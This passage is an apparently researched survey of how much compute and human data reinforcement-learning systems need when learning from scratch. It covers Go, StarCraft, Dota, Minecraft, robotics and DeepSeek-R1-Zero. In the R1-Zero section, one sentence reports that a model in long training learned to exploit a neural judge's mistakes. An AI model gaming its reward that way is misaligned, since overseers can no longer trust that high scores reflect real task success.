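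A second source of confusion is that AlphaGo Zero played matches on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's AI chips, but trained on far more hardware. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), training used around 2,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 graphics processors to update the network.

The published network design allows a rough estimate of compute in FLOP. The smaller network has 38 main layers, each of which applies 256 × 256 × 9 parameters at each of 361 points, so one evaluation takes about 16 billion FLOP. Training on a position takes about three times as much compute. The estimate for the human-trained network assumes 800,000 updates with 2,048 positions each.

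| Training | Approximate FLOP |
| --- | --- |
| Human-trained network, complete run | 8 × 10^19 |
| Self-taught player, first 24 hours | 8 × 10^21 |
| Self-taught player, 3 days | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| Self-taught player, 40 days | 3 × 10^23 |

These figures are somewhat too high if the program often reused earlier evaluations. Still, by the time self-play had clearly overtaken imitation, it had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the whole human-trained run. Almost all of this went into generating games, with less than 1% spent on updating the network.

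In Go, with the methods of 2017, self-play from scratch overtook imitation alone at a measured budget of somewhat less than 10^22 FLOP. If the human-trained player had used the same extra compute for self-play, it might have stayed ahead for longer, or permanently.

The estimate for the 40-day run is consistent with *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), which lists AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first two models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Each used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model, and language models did not reach that scale until 2020.

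The same caution about hours applies to AlphaZero, which used a more general version of the method. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours. It used 5,000 TPUs to generate games, and a single TPU would have needed more than two years to generate as many. The full runs took 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go.

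Epoch AI lists 5,064 processors and 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP for AlphaZero. The FLOP figure probably excludes self-play, because updating the Go network alone would have taken about that much compute.

### How far the cost has fallen

KataGo, an open-source Go program, also starts from random play without human games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compared it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. ELF used 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo overtook it after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years.

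That comparison is the source of the claim that KataGo cut compute 50-fold. Wu also compared KataGo and ELF by a cruder measure, the number of self-play evaluations multiplied by network size, and got about the same factor. He had to estimate ELF's number of evaluations from the average length of its games. Compared with Leela Zero, another replication, the reduction was about tenfold.

Part of the saving in compute came from starting with a small network. KataGo's first network used about one twenty-fourth as much compute per evaluation as its last. KataGo also varied how deeply it searched. As Wu explains, each game provides "only one noisy binary result", so learning to predict the winner requires many games. But learning better moves requires deep searches. KataGo therefore searched deeply on a quarter of its turns, with 600 simulations at first and 1,000 later, and used only these turns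 for training. On the others it used 100 simulations at first and 200 later, to finish the game with less compute.

To measure what each technique contributed, Wu removed them one at a time in shorter runs of about two days.

| Technique removed | Training time needed for the same strength |
| --- | --- |
| Mixture of deep and quick searches | 1.37 times |
| Forced trials of unlikely moves, with the wasted ones removed from the targets | 1.25 times |
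| Network layers that combine information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and rules for ending games | 1.55 times |

These factors multiply to about 9, not 50. Wu suspects that several techniques help more in longer runs and that engineering differences explain some of the rest. The techniques in the last two rows depend on knowledge of Go, and their factors multiply to about 2.6. For example, predicting who will own each point shows which part of the board the network misjudged, whereas the result alone shows only that something went wrong. Human knowledge therefore reduced the compute needed to learn from scratch, even though the training used no examples of human play.

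If the 50-fold saving applied from the start of training, the crossover budget would fall to about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, only two or three times the compute used for the human-trained run. But three of the techniques had little effect early in training, so the saving at that stage could be less than 50-fold.

The cost has continued to fall. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who has been rebuilding AlphaGo, estimated in a May 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a few thousand dollars of rented compute can now achieve what once took a research team and millions of dollars. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a chess program from random parameters in two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The program played 3.25 million games using about 100 billion simulations, one sixteenth as many simulations as AlphaGo Zero used in its three-day run.

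Braun tested the finished program against versions of Stockfish 13 with limited search. The program's rating was 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, and 3,251 with 100,000. Much of its strength therefore comes from compute used during play, which a comparison of training compute alone would leave out.

Later projects can also reuse the games from an earlier run. *Chessformer* (2026) calls generating games by far the most compute-intensive part of the AlphaZero process, and skips it by training on games from a 2024 run of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero. The model therefore learns by imitating demonstrations from a strong program rather than from humans.

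### Starting self-play from human games

Human games can take a program further than the 2017 results might suggest. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) introduced CrazyAra, a program for a form of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. It learned only from 569,537 human games, without any RL, in a day and a half. Using search during play made it stronger than most of the people it had imitated, and it beat the 2017 world champion 4–1, although he was rated more than 400 points above the average player in its training data.

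CrazyAra's developers later trained the human-trained network further with self-play. They generated a million games in 18 days on three graphics processors, using about a tenth of the GPU time of KataGo's original run. The program then beat Stockfish's crazyhouse version 61–36, with three draws. But crazyhouse and Go are too different for this comparison to show how much compute the human data saved. Neither Master nor CrazyAra provides a direct test, in which two identical networks would get the same self-play budget and only one would start from human games.

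There are also alternatives to human data for getting through the slow early phase, when the network's evaluations are still noise and guide the search badly. In *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements*, Wang, Preuss and Plaat (2020) used older techniques, including rollouts, to help the search at the start of training. A rollout ends in a real win or loss, so it provides some information even when the network is untrained. Most of the techniques they tried improved results in three small board games. If such methods also work in large games, they would weaken the case for starting from human data.

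### Why these games suit self-play

Every game of Go ends with a winner, so a program that plays at random doesn't need luck to get its first reward, as it would with the combination lock. Self-play then keeps the results informative as the program improves.

The rules are also exact, so a program can look ahead by simulating moves and can score the final position without judgement. Human players often stop before the end and agree on which stones are dead, but this takes skill that an untrained program lacks. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor rules, a version of the Go rules in which the score is always well defined.

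MuZero started without the rules, learned its own model of how moves change the game, and searched inside that model. The approach therefore applies to more problems, but it still depends on many attempts, in a real or simulated environment, that each use few resources.

The search then provides a target for every move. If it identified exactly one best move among 361, each target would contain about 8.5 bits, for a total of about 1,700 over a 200-move game. The game's result contains at most one bit. In practice the network learns less than 1,700 bits from the targets, because it already assigns high probability to many of these moves. The program computes the targets using only the rules and its own evaluations, with 1,600 evaluations per move.

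The Dwarkesh Podcast interview makes a similar comparison with language models, where simple RL must work out which of perhaps 100,000 tokens led to the right answer. According to its introduction, AlphaGo's search suggests a strictly better action at every move. Silver and colleagues say only that search usually finds much stronger moves, and it can fail if it is too shallow. Braun notes that searches that use little compute mostly repeat the network's first preference, so the network learns little from them.

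These programs can also learn narrow skills. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) reports the criticism that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could not handle variations of their games without more training, which weakens the comparison with a person who learns from nothing. KataGo partly avoids this problem because it trained on different board sizes and rules, but its developer had to choose those variations.

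Other tasks lack one or more of these advantages. Cooperative games reward players for following human conventions, as Diplomacy showed, and many video games hide information and make the player wait much longer for a result.

### What self-play can miss

Self-play trains a program to beat opponents like itself, which can leave weaknesses that those opponents never exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo found by training another program specifically to beat it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a few of the attacker's own, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late to save the ring.

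A human expert learned to use the attack without a computer's help, and it can still work when KataGo runs ten million simulations per move. More search does not reliably help because the search depends on the network. If the network rates the ring as safe in nearly every position it evaluates, the simulations will repeat the mistake. More training did not remove the weakness either, although KataGo's later networks had used over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as much as the original run.

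KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defense by training new attackers against the updated versions. One attacker used a new form of the ring and won 65% of games against a December 2023 version running 4,096 simulations per move. The developer then added positions from that attacker too, but a different attacker won 56% of games against a May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move.

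The newest attacker won less often than the original had, so the defence made the attack harder. But KataGo still did not learn the general principle. The attackers had changed the shape of the stones inside the ring, which makes little difference to correct play, and people handle all these positions easily.

Like DORA in two-player Diplomacy, KataGo is superhuman in ordinary play but still far from an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent could exploit. Starting from human games might not have prevented this weakness, since ordinary players have little reason to build such rings and their games would contain few examples. In this case, the training data lacked games against an opponent that played differently from both KataGo and most people.

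## What does starting from scratch cost in video games and robotics?

StarCraft II is much less suited to self-play than Go. Two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, and each sees only the enemy units within sight of their own units. There are about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and a player takes thousands of actions before finding out who won.

### StarCraft II with and without human games

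In 2019, DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league in StarCraft II, and outranked 99.8% of rated players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used human games throughout its training:

- The network first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%.
- During RL, a penalty discouraged it from departing from this imitation policy, as with Diplodocus.
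- In some games, AlphaStar earned extra reward for following the strategy of a randomly chosen human player, such as the order of that player's first 20 buildings and units.
- AlphaStar practised against a league of other agents, including "exploiters" that looked for weaknesses. From time to time an exploiter went back to the imitation policy and began again.

The imitation policy alone outranked 84% of human players. Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments on a single map to measure what the human data added.

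| Use of human data | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| None, only RL | 149 |
| Imitation, no RL | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| Imitation, then RL with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts has a rating of 0 and the game's "very easy" built-in opponent has 418. So RL without human data had learned something, but not enough to match that opponent.

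In StarCraft, RL improved the imitation policy by 464 points with a penalty for departing from human play, but by only 84 without it. In Diplomacy, the penalty helped because players need partners who share their conventions. StarCraft has only two players with opposite interests, so the benefit must have another cause, and Vinyals and colleagues attribute it to exploration. An agent that fights well with ground units will play worse at first if it builds aircraft, so RL discourages aircraft before the agent has learned to use them. The penalty keeps the agent using such strategies long enough to improve them.

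However, these experiments stopped after 10^10 steps, equivalent to about 2.3 days of the full run. Vinyals and colleagues report that in the full run, each agent's training system processed about 50,000 steps a second for 44 days, or about 1.9 × 10^11 steps. The experiments show that learning from scratch is far behind after 10^10 steps, but they don't show where it would level off.

DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), went further and said there would be "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without some prior knowledge. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, and results from another program six months earlier gave reason to doubt it.

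### Dota 2 from scratch

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, much of the map is hidden, and each player chooses among thousands of possible actions about 20,000 times. In April 2019, a program called OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. It had learned by playing against itself, without human games.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of those games, which counted as wins for the program. Without them, its win rate is 99.0%.

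Training took 180 days, spread over ten months, and used 770 petaFLOP/s-days of compute. One petaFLOP/s-day is 10^15 FLOP per second for a day, so the total was about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, between the estimates above for AlphaGo Zero's short and long runs.

OpenAI estimated that OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 system, trained on about 45,000 years of play. Figures from Berner and colleagues give a similar total. The system processed roughly 1 million time steps per second, and each step covers about 0.13 seconds of play. Over 180 days, that makes about 66,000 years, although the system may have trained on some steps more than once. A person who plays eight hours a day for 20 years gets less than seven years of practice.

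OpenAI Five did without human games, but its developers put human knowledge into other parts of the system:

- They designed a reward that also counted events during the game, such as deaths and collected resources. They based it on their own familiarity with Dota 2, and found these extra signals important for successful training.
- Hand-written scripts decided in which order characters bought items and abilities.
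- The program received the state of the game as lists of numbers. Drawing every frame and learning from the images would have multiplied the cost.
- It supported only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and the developers left out a few items.

Learning from scratch worked in Dota 2 but failed in the StarCraft experiment. One possible reason is the reward, because a program rewarded for collecting gold can improve before it wins a game. Another is the amount of training. OpenAI Five processed about 1.6 × 10^13 steps, over a thousand times as many as the StarCraft agent. The games differ too, so we can't tell how much each of these mattered. But the Dota result shows that a program can learn without human examples even in a game with a hidden map and thousands of decisions per game.

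OpenAI Five's developers changed the program or the game about every two weeks. Berner and colleagues say that retraining from random parameters each time would have taken far too much compute, so they transferred what the old network had learned to the new one. They did this "surgery" more than twenty times. One change came eight days before the match against the champions. Even a project that uses no human data may have to build on earlier training most of the time.

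### Two routes to a diamond in Minecraft

Minecraft is an open-ended game in which players collect materials and make tools from them. To mine a diamond, a player first has to chop down a tree, turn the logs into planks, build a crafting table, and make wooden, stone and iron tools.

The web has an enormous number of Minecraft videos, but they don't show which keys the player pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, solved this problem in four steps:

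1. They paid people to play and recorded their keys and mouse movements.
2. They trained a network on 1,962 hours of these recordings to work out the action at each moment of a video. This is easier than deciding what to do next, because the network can also look at later frames. It got 90.6% of key presses right.
3. They used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a second network to imitate the labelled actions. That took 720 graphics processors nine days.
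4. They improved the second network with RL.

After step 3, the network could chop wood and build crafting tables, but it made only 0.19 tables an hour, while the paid players made 5.44. After step 4, it could make diamond tools, which take a proficient person more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions.

Even collecting wood was nearly impossible for RL starting from random parameters. The system used the same mouse and keyboard controls as people, at 20 actions a second, and a player must attack a tree for 60 actions in a row to get one log. A random policy that attacks half the time would succeed about once in 10^18 tries. Baker and colleagues concluded that tasks like these are impossible to learn from scratch through RL.

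DreamerV3 later found diamonds in Minecraft without any human data. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, 2025) trained each agent for 100 million environment steps on a single graphics processor. At 20 steps a second, this would be about 58 days of play.

DreamerV3 saves real experience by learning a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. It works like this:

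1. The agent plays and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it got.
2. The world model learns to compress each image into a short code, and to predict the next code and the reward from the current code and the chosen action.
3. The policy practises inside these predictions. It begins at a stored situation and imagines a short series of actions, while a critic estimates the reward that would follow.
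4. The improved policy goes back to the real game, where it collects experience that can correct the model's errors.

An agent that learns a model of its environment can simulate many steps from each real one, so it needs fewer real steps but more computation for each. It also learns from steps that bring no reward, because it can compare the model's prediction with every new image.

The two Minecraft projects differ in much more than human data.

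| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human examples | about 70,000 hours of video | none |
| Controls | mouse and keyboard | a short list of actions, with crafting as a single action |
| Breaking blocks | at normal speed | faster than normal |
| Hardware | 720 graphics processors for 9 days, before RL | one graphics processor |
| Result | diamond tools | diamonds |

The controls may matter most. If breaking a log in Minecraft took five attacks instead of 60, a random policy would get a log in about 32 tries. DreamerV3 also earned a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way to the diamond. People who knew the route chose these process rewards.

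DreamerV3 therefore shows that an agent can learn from scratch to find diamonds in Minecraft, but not that ordinary RL can do so with human controls. For the same reason, the difference in hardware doesn't measure how much extra compute using human data requires. Measuring that would take two runs with the same controls, rewards and learning algorithm that differ only in the starting policy.

### What people already know when they start to play

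People learn a new video game quickly partly because of what they already know. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested how much this knowledge matters, using a simple game of ladders, enemies and a key. The researchers redrew the game so that, for example, ladders no longer looked like ladders and objects no longer stood out from the background.

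Removing enough of these cues, without changing the rules, raised the time people needed to finish the game from about two minutes to more than 20. Knowing that objects matter and that similar-looking things behave alike helped people more than recognising a particular object. An RL agent depended much less on most of these cues because it started without prior knowledge, such as what a ladder is.

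So comparing a person with an untrained network means comparing a learner who has years of experience with one who has none. Even the 20 minutes underestimates how long a person would take to learn from scratch, because the players still knew how to use a keyboard, expected the game to have a goal, and could remember what they had tried.

Machines can reduce the difference without human data, at least in some Atari games. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN used 200 million frames per game, or about 38 days of play, and did about as well as a human tester on roughly half of 49 games. Five years later, Agent57 became the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard set, but it needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of play. *Human-Level Atari 200× Faster* (Kapturowski and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that did the same with about 400 million frames, or 77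 days.

EfficientZero, a 2021 descendant of MuZero, trained on only 400,000 frames per game, less than two hours of play and about as much practice as the human testers had. It searched ahead in a learned world model, and its average score over 26 games was higher than theirs. But it did not beat the testers at every game, and the 26 games do not include those where exploration is hardest, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

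These figures measure the amount of play, not compute. EfficientZero does far more calculation per frame than DQN, so it reduced the play needed by much more than the total compute. That trade may not be worthwhile on a fast Atari simulator, where play takes little time. It makes more sense when each attempt takes real time and can break something, as in robotics.

### Walking robots

Learning from scratch works well for walking because the robot can do nearly all its practice in simulation. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid's walking policy from random parameters in less than an hour on one consumer graphics card. The policy then ran on a real robot outdoors without further training.

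The graphics card simulates about a thousand robots at once. Training varies the simulated physics between episodes so the policy can't depend on exact values that would be wrong in reality. The hour doesn't include the search for good training settings, which took about ten hours on the same kind of card and reduced training from about seven hours to half an hour. Without this much parallel practice, none of the methods that Huang and colleagues tried completed the task within 48 hours.

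A robot may still have to adapt to conditions that the simulator didn't include. Random exploration is dangerous for a humanoid, which falls over easily, so Huang and colleagues let it explore only inside a world model. In the new environment, the robot follows its policy without random variation, and the model learns from the results. The model's equations already account for gravity and the robot's mass and shape, so its network predicts only what they leave out, mainly friction and the forces of contact with the ground. Huang and colleagues used a second simulator as the new environment for this stage.

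An earlier study they cite, by Levy and colleagues in 2024, applied the same idea to a real four-legged robot, which learned to walk from three minutes of real data. The robot needed no human examples, but its model included physics that people had developed over a few centuries.

Walking suits this approach because the body and the ground are fairly easy to simulate, and the designer can measure the robot's speed and whether it is upright at every moment. Even an untrained robot stays up longer on some attempts than on others, so its rewards vary from the start. The same walking skill is also useful in many places.

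### Robot hands

Handling objects is harder to learn this way. A simulator for household work would need thousands of objects, including cloth and liquids, with realistic contact at every fingertip. The natural reward often comes only at the end of the task, such as when the cap is off a bottle. In 2019, OpenAI did train a robot hand in simulation to turn a Rubik's Cube, but the hand only had to learn to handle that one object. Much recent work therefore starts from recordings of people.

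*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used 20,854 hours of video from cameras that people wore on their heads. Software estimated how the wrists and fingers moved and converted this into movements of a robot hand with 22 joints. A model first learned to predict those movements. It then trained briefly on about 50 hours of human recordings and four hours of robot recordings of similar tasks, to adapt to the robot's own cameras and joints. Finally, it learned each test task from up to 100 demonstrations in which a person controlled the robot remotely.

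The five tasks included separating a card from a deck, unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. Training on human video improved average task completion by over 55% compared with a model trained "from scratch". Performance improved as the amount of video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours.

But "from scratch" here means only that the comparison model skipped the human video. It still imitated the same human-controlled demonstrations, and neither model used RL, so the experiment compares training on a lot of human data with training on a little.

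The two models also received different amounts of compute. By the published settings, the video stage processed about 160 times as many training examples as the final stage, and the comparison model went through only the final stage. Repeating its 100 demonstrations 160 times as often would probably not have helped much, so the comparison is reasonable for someone short of robot data. But it does not show how the two approaches compare when given equal compute.

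In *Where Do Human-to-Robot Transfer Gains Come From?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found much less consistent benefits. They trained a small network on recordings of people's hands, moved its central part into a policy for a simulated robot, and then trained that policy to imitate a scripted expert. They compared it with a policy whose central part started with random parameters, using six tasks and two random seeds for training.

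| What the robot could observe | Change from human data, first seed | Change from human data, second seed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images and exact positions of objects | +6.4 points | +2.3 points |
| Images, without the exact positions | −11.9 points | +3.4 points |

The researchers had expected human data to help more when the robot had less information, but one of the two seeds showed the opposite. Results on single tasks varied even more between seeds. On the tap-opening task with full information, human data added 41 points with one seed and subtracted 3 with the other. More data did not clearly help either. In a larger experiment with 20 tasks, the average success rate was 53.7% with 5,000 randomly selected recordings and 50.0% with all 40,000, though the difference is within the margin of error.

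The two studies don't contradict each other. Zheng and colleagues used a much larger model, kept all of it for the later stages, and aligned human and robot movements carefully. Li and colleagues transferred only part of a small network, and with two or three seeds they can't rule out a useful gain or a loss. But their results show that human data doesn't automatically help, and that a single training run can mislead. Zheng and colleagues also trained each model with only two seeds, but their gains were much larger and appeared on all five tasks.

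### Demonstrations followed by RL

A closer test of the question adds RL after the demonstrations. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, did this on 15 simulated tasks of moving and handling objects, and counted the environment steps the robot needed to reach a target score. They deliberately used a mediocre demonstrator, which scored only 65% of the target.

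When the policy first imitated the demonstrator, RL needed 69% fewer steps on average than when it started from random parameters. When the critic was also trained in advance, RL needed 86% fewer. On two of the tasks shown in detail, a policy with an untrained critic initially became worse than the demonstrator it had copied, which agrees with Uchendu and colleagues' finding that an untrained critic can destroy a good starting policy.

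These averages exclude tasks on which RL from scratch never reached the target within a million steps, so they may understate the benefit. But the demonstrators were RL policies trained from scratch, and Kernbach and colleagues count the steps for recording the demonstrations but not those for training the demonstrators, so the saving applies to someone who already has a competent demonstrator, human or not.

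Imitation can also make later RL worse by copying the demonstrations too exactly. Suppose a person picks up a cup by the handle nine times out of ten and by the rim otherwise. Ten demonstrations have a 35% chance of never showing the rim grip. Plain imitation then gives that grip a probability of zero, and RL can't reinforce a grip that the robot never tries, even if it is better.

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* that this can happen in general. On some tasks, plain imitation from too few demonstrations leaves out actions the robot needs to match the demonstrator, and practicing only the copied actions can't make up for it. This is a small-scale version of the permanent floor in the invented curves, but it comes from having too little human data, not from the data being human.

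Wagenmaker and colleagues address this by training the policy to allow for actions the demonstrator might have taken but didn't show. For example, if there are two possible grips and no prior preference between them, the rim would still have a probability of 1 in 12 after ten demonstrations that all use the handle. The policy stays close to plain imitation where there are many demonstrations and tries more actions where there are few. They prove that this need not make the policy worse before RL begins, and report that RL then improved it more efficiently, both in simulation and on real robots.

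## Has any language model been trained by reward alone?

Apparently no general-purpose language model, one that can hold a conversation, explain a text and write a program, has been trained by reward alone. Developers of language models, like many roboticists, start with imitation and then use RL. Some models have "zero" in their names, and researchers describe others as trained "from scratch", but those discussed here that use human language all learned it from text before receiving any reward. An obscure exception may exist, but even Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), who argue for a reward-first model in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, call RL from scratch on natural language infeasible.

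### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the best-known model with "zero" in its name, Guo, Yang and colleagues (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025) applied RL directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. They skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try.

Guo and colleagues gave the model a short instruction to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each between tags. A response could earn two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags properly. Simple programs checked the answers by comparing a number with the reference answer or running code against test cases. The researchers avoided using a neural network as the judge because they had found that a model in long training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

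The RL algorithm was GRPO, which compares several responses to the same question:

1. The model writes 16 responses to each of 32 questions.
2. The checking programs give each response a reward.
3. For each response, the algorithm calculates the advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the average of its group:

```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

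4. The algorithm makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more likely, and those of responses with a negative advantage less likely.

If 4 of the 16 responses are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, ignoring the reward for tags. Each right response then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

| Right responses out of 16 | Advantage of a right one | Advantage of a wrong one |
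| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalise |

A single right answer in a group has a large effect, but a group without any teaches the model nothing about how to get the answer right. At the start of training, the model solved 15.6% of the 2024 AIME problems. At that pass rate, about 93% of groups contain at least one right answer. If the pass rate had been one in a million, the whole run of 10,400 steps and 5.3 million responses would have produced about five right answers. An untrained network that chose among 100,000 tokens with equal probability would write a given ten-token answer once in 10^50 attempts.

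GRPO also limits the size of each update and adds a small penalty for moving away from a reference model. In Diplomacy and StarCraft, a similar penalty kept agents close to human play throughout training. For this language model, the developers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the model could keep moving gradually away from its starting point as long as doing so increased its rewards.

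### What changed, and what was already there

By the end of training, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME problems in one attempt, or 86.7% when it took the most common answer among 16. On the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The base model's training text ran until July 2024, so it could have included solutions to that year's AIME. But memorised solutions are unlikely to explain all of these results, because R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad held after that date.

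Other abilities changed much less. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Before RL | R1-Zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 15.6 | 77.9 |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 87.1 | 88.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 64.4 | 68.9 |
| DROP, questions about a passage | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| SimpleQA, little-known facts | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| IF-Eval, instructions about the form of an answer | 58.6 | 46.6 |

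The base model could already read a passage and answer most exam questions. Even the gain on SimpleQA probably came from better use of facts it had learned from text, because the RL questions covered mathematics, science, programming and logic.

DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues write that this text included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore a significant amount of written-out reasoning. They think this allowed the model to produce plausible solutions, which RL could then select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned indirectly from those models.

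People contributed to the RL stage too. The training questions included 26,000 mathematics problems (from school exams to olympiads), 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 25,000 programming tasks and 15,000 logic puzzles. Computers generated some of the puzzles, but most of the other questions and their reference answers came from human exams, competitions and software projects. The "Zero" in R1-Zero therefore means that the model saw no worked solutions between pretraining and RL.

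R1-Zero was hard to use because it mixed English and Chinese in the same response and its reasoning was difficult to read. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added thousands of examples in a conversational style, more RL, and about 800,000 supervised examples. R1 scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME, at 79.8%, but its IF-Eval score rose to 83.3%. Guo and colleagues say that a reliable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing, where no simple program can check the answer. For those tasks they used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of RL. A general-purpose model trained by reward alone would need a reward for these tasks too.

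### How much of the compute went to RL

R1-Zero's RL stage ran on 512 H800 graphics processors for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, this comes to $202,000.

Pretraining the base model took far more compute than the RL. V3-Base uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and by a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If each H800 sustained 300 to 450 trillion FLOP per second, that is 2 to 3 million GPU-hours, or 20 to 30 times as many as the RL took.

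If responses averaged about 6,000 tokens, R1-Zero generated roughly 30 billion tokens during RL, 0.2% as many as its base model was trained on. RL used 3% to 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, so each token took about 20 times as much GPU time, partly because models generate text more slowly than they process existing text.

The RL stage was short because pretraining had already made the model able to solve some of the problems, so the $202,000 doesn't show that learning by reward is cheap.

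Developers have since increased the compute they use for RL. A tenfold increase, like the one from o1 to o3, would bring R1-Zero's RL to about a million GPU-hours, between a third and a half of what V3-Base's pretraining used. A 20- to 30-fold increase would match the pretraining. But even a model trained with more compute on RL than on text would not have learned from scratch, because the text would still have determined which responses it could produce when RL began.

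### Absolute Zero

R1-Zero still needed people to write its problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed this dependence by having one model invent tasks and solve them. Each task concerns a short program, an input and the output. Take a program that drops the first number in a list and doubles the others, so that [3, 5, 8] becomes [10, 16]. The model can practise three kinds of reasoning:

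- Deduction: it sees the program and the input, and works out the output.
- Abduction: it sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that would produce it.
- Induction: it sees inputs with their outputs, and writes the program.

To create a deduction task, for example, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs them to get the correct output. Python also checks the solution, so nobody has to supply the answer. The model earns a reward of 1 for solving a task. For inventing one, it earns

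```
1 − (share of attempts that solve the task)
```

but nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A task that the model solves in 1 of 8 attempts is worth 0.875, and one that it solves in 7 of 8 is worth 0.125. The reward therefore encourages the model to invent problems at the edge of its ability.

The resulting model averaged 1.8 points higher on mathematics and programming tests than earlier models trained with RL on human-written problems. Training on invented programming tasks also raised its average mathematics score by 10.9 points, or by 15.2 when training started from a version specialised in code. These results are good evidence that a pretrained model can improve its reasoning without human-written problems, at least where a computer can check the answers.

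Zhao and colleagues compare their method to AlphaZero, which also learned by self-play. AlphaZero started with random parameters, whereas their system started with pretrained models that could already read instructions and write Python. An untrained network would hardly ever write a program that runs, so it would have almost no tasks to practise on.

The results also depended on the pretrained model. The code-specialised models gained 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. The weakest model gained the least, though one might expect it to gain the most if inventing tasks could replace pretraining, since it had the most to learn. These gains don't separate the effect of size from the effect of pretraining, because larger networks may learn more from the same training. A comparison at 7 billion parameters holds size constant. The code-specialised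 model began 3.6 points behind the ordinary one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead, which suggests that its extra training on code made practising on self-invented tasks more useful.

Some proposed rewards don't require a correct answer. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists rewards for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers, rewards based on how certain the model is, and random rewards. These rely even more on what the model already knows. A majority vote is useful only if the right answer is usually the most common one, and an untrained network's most common answer would be noise. A random reward contains no information about the task, so any improvement in reasoning would have to come from abilities the model already had.

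### Rewards for predicting ordinary text

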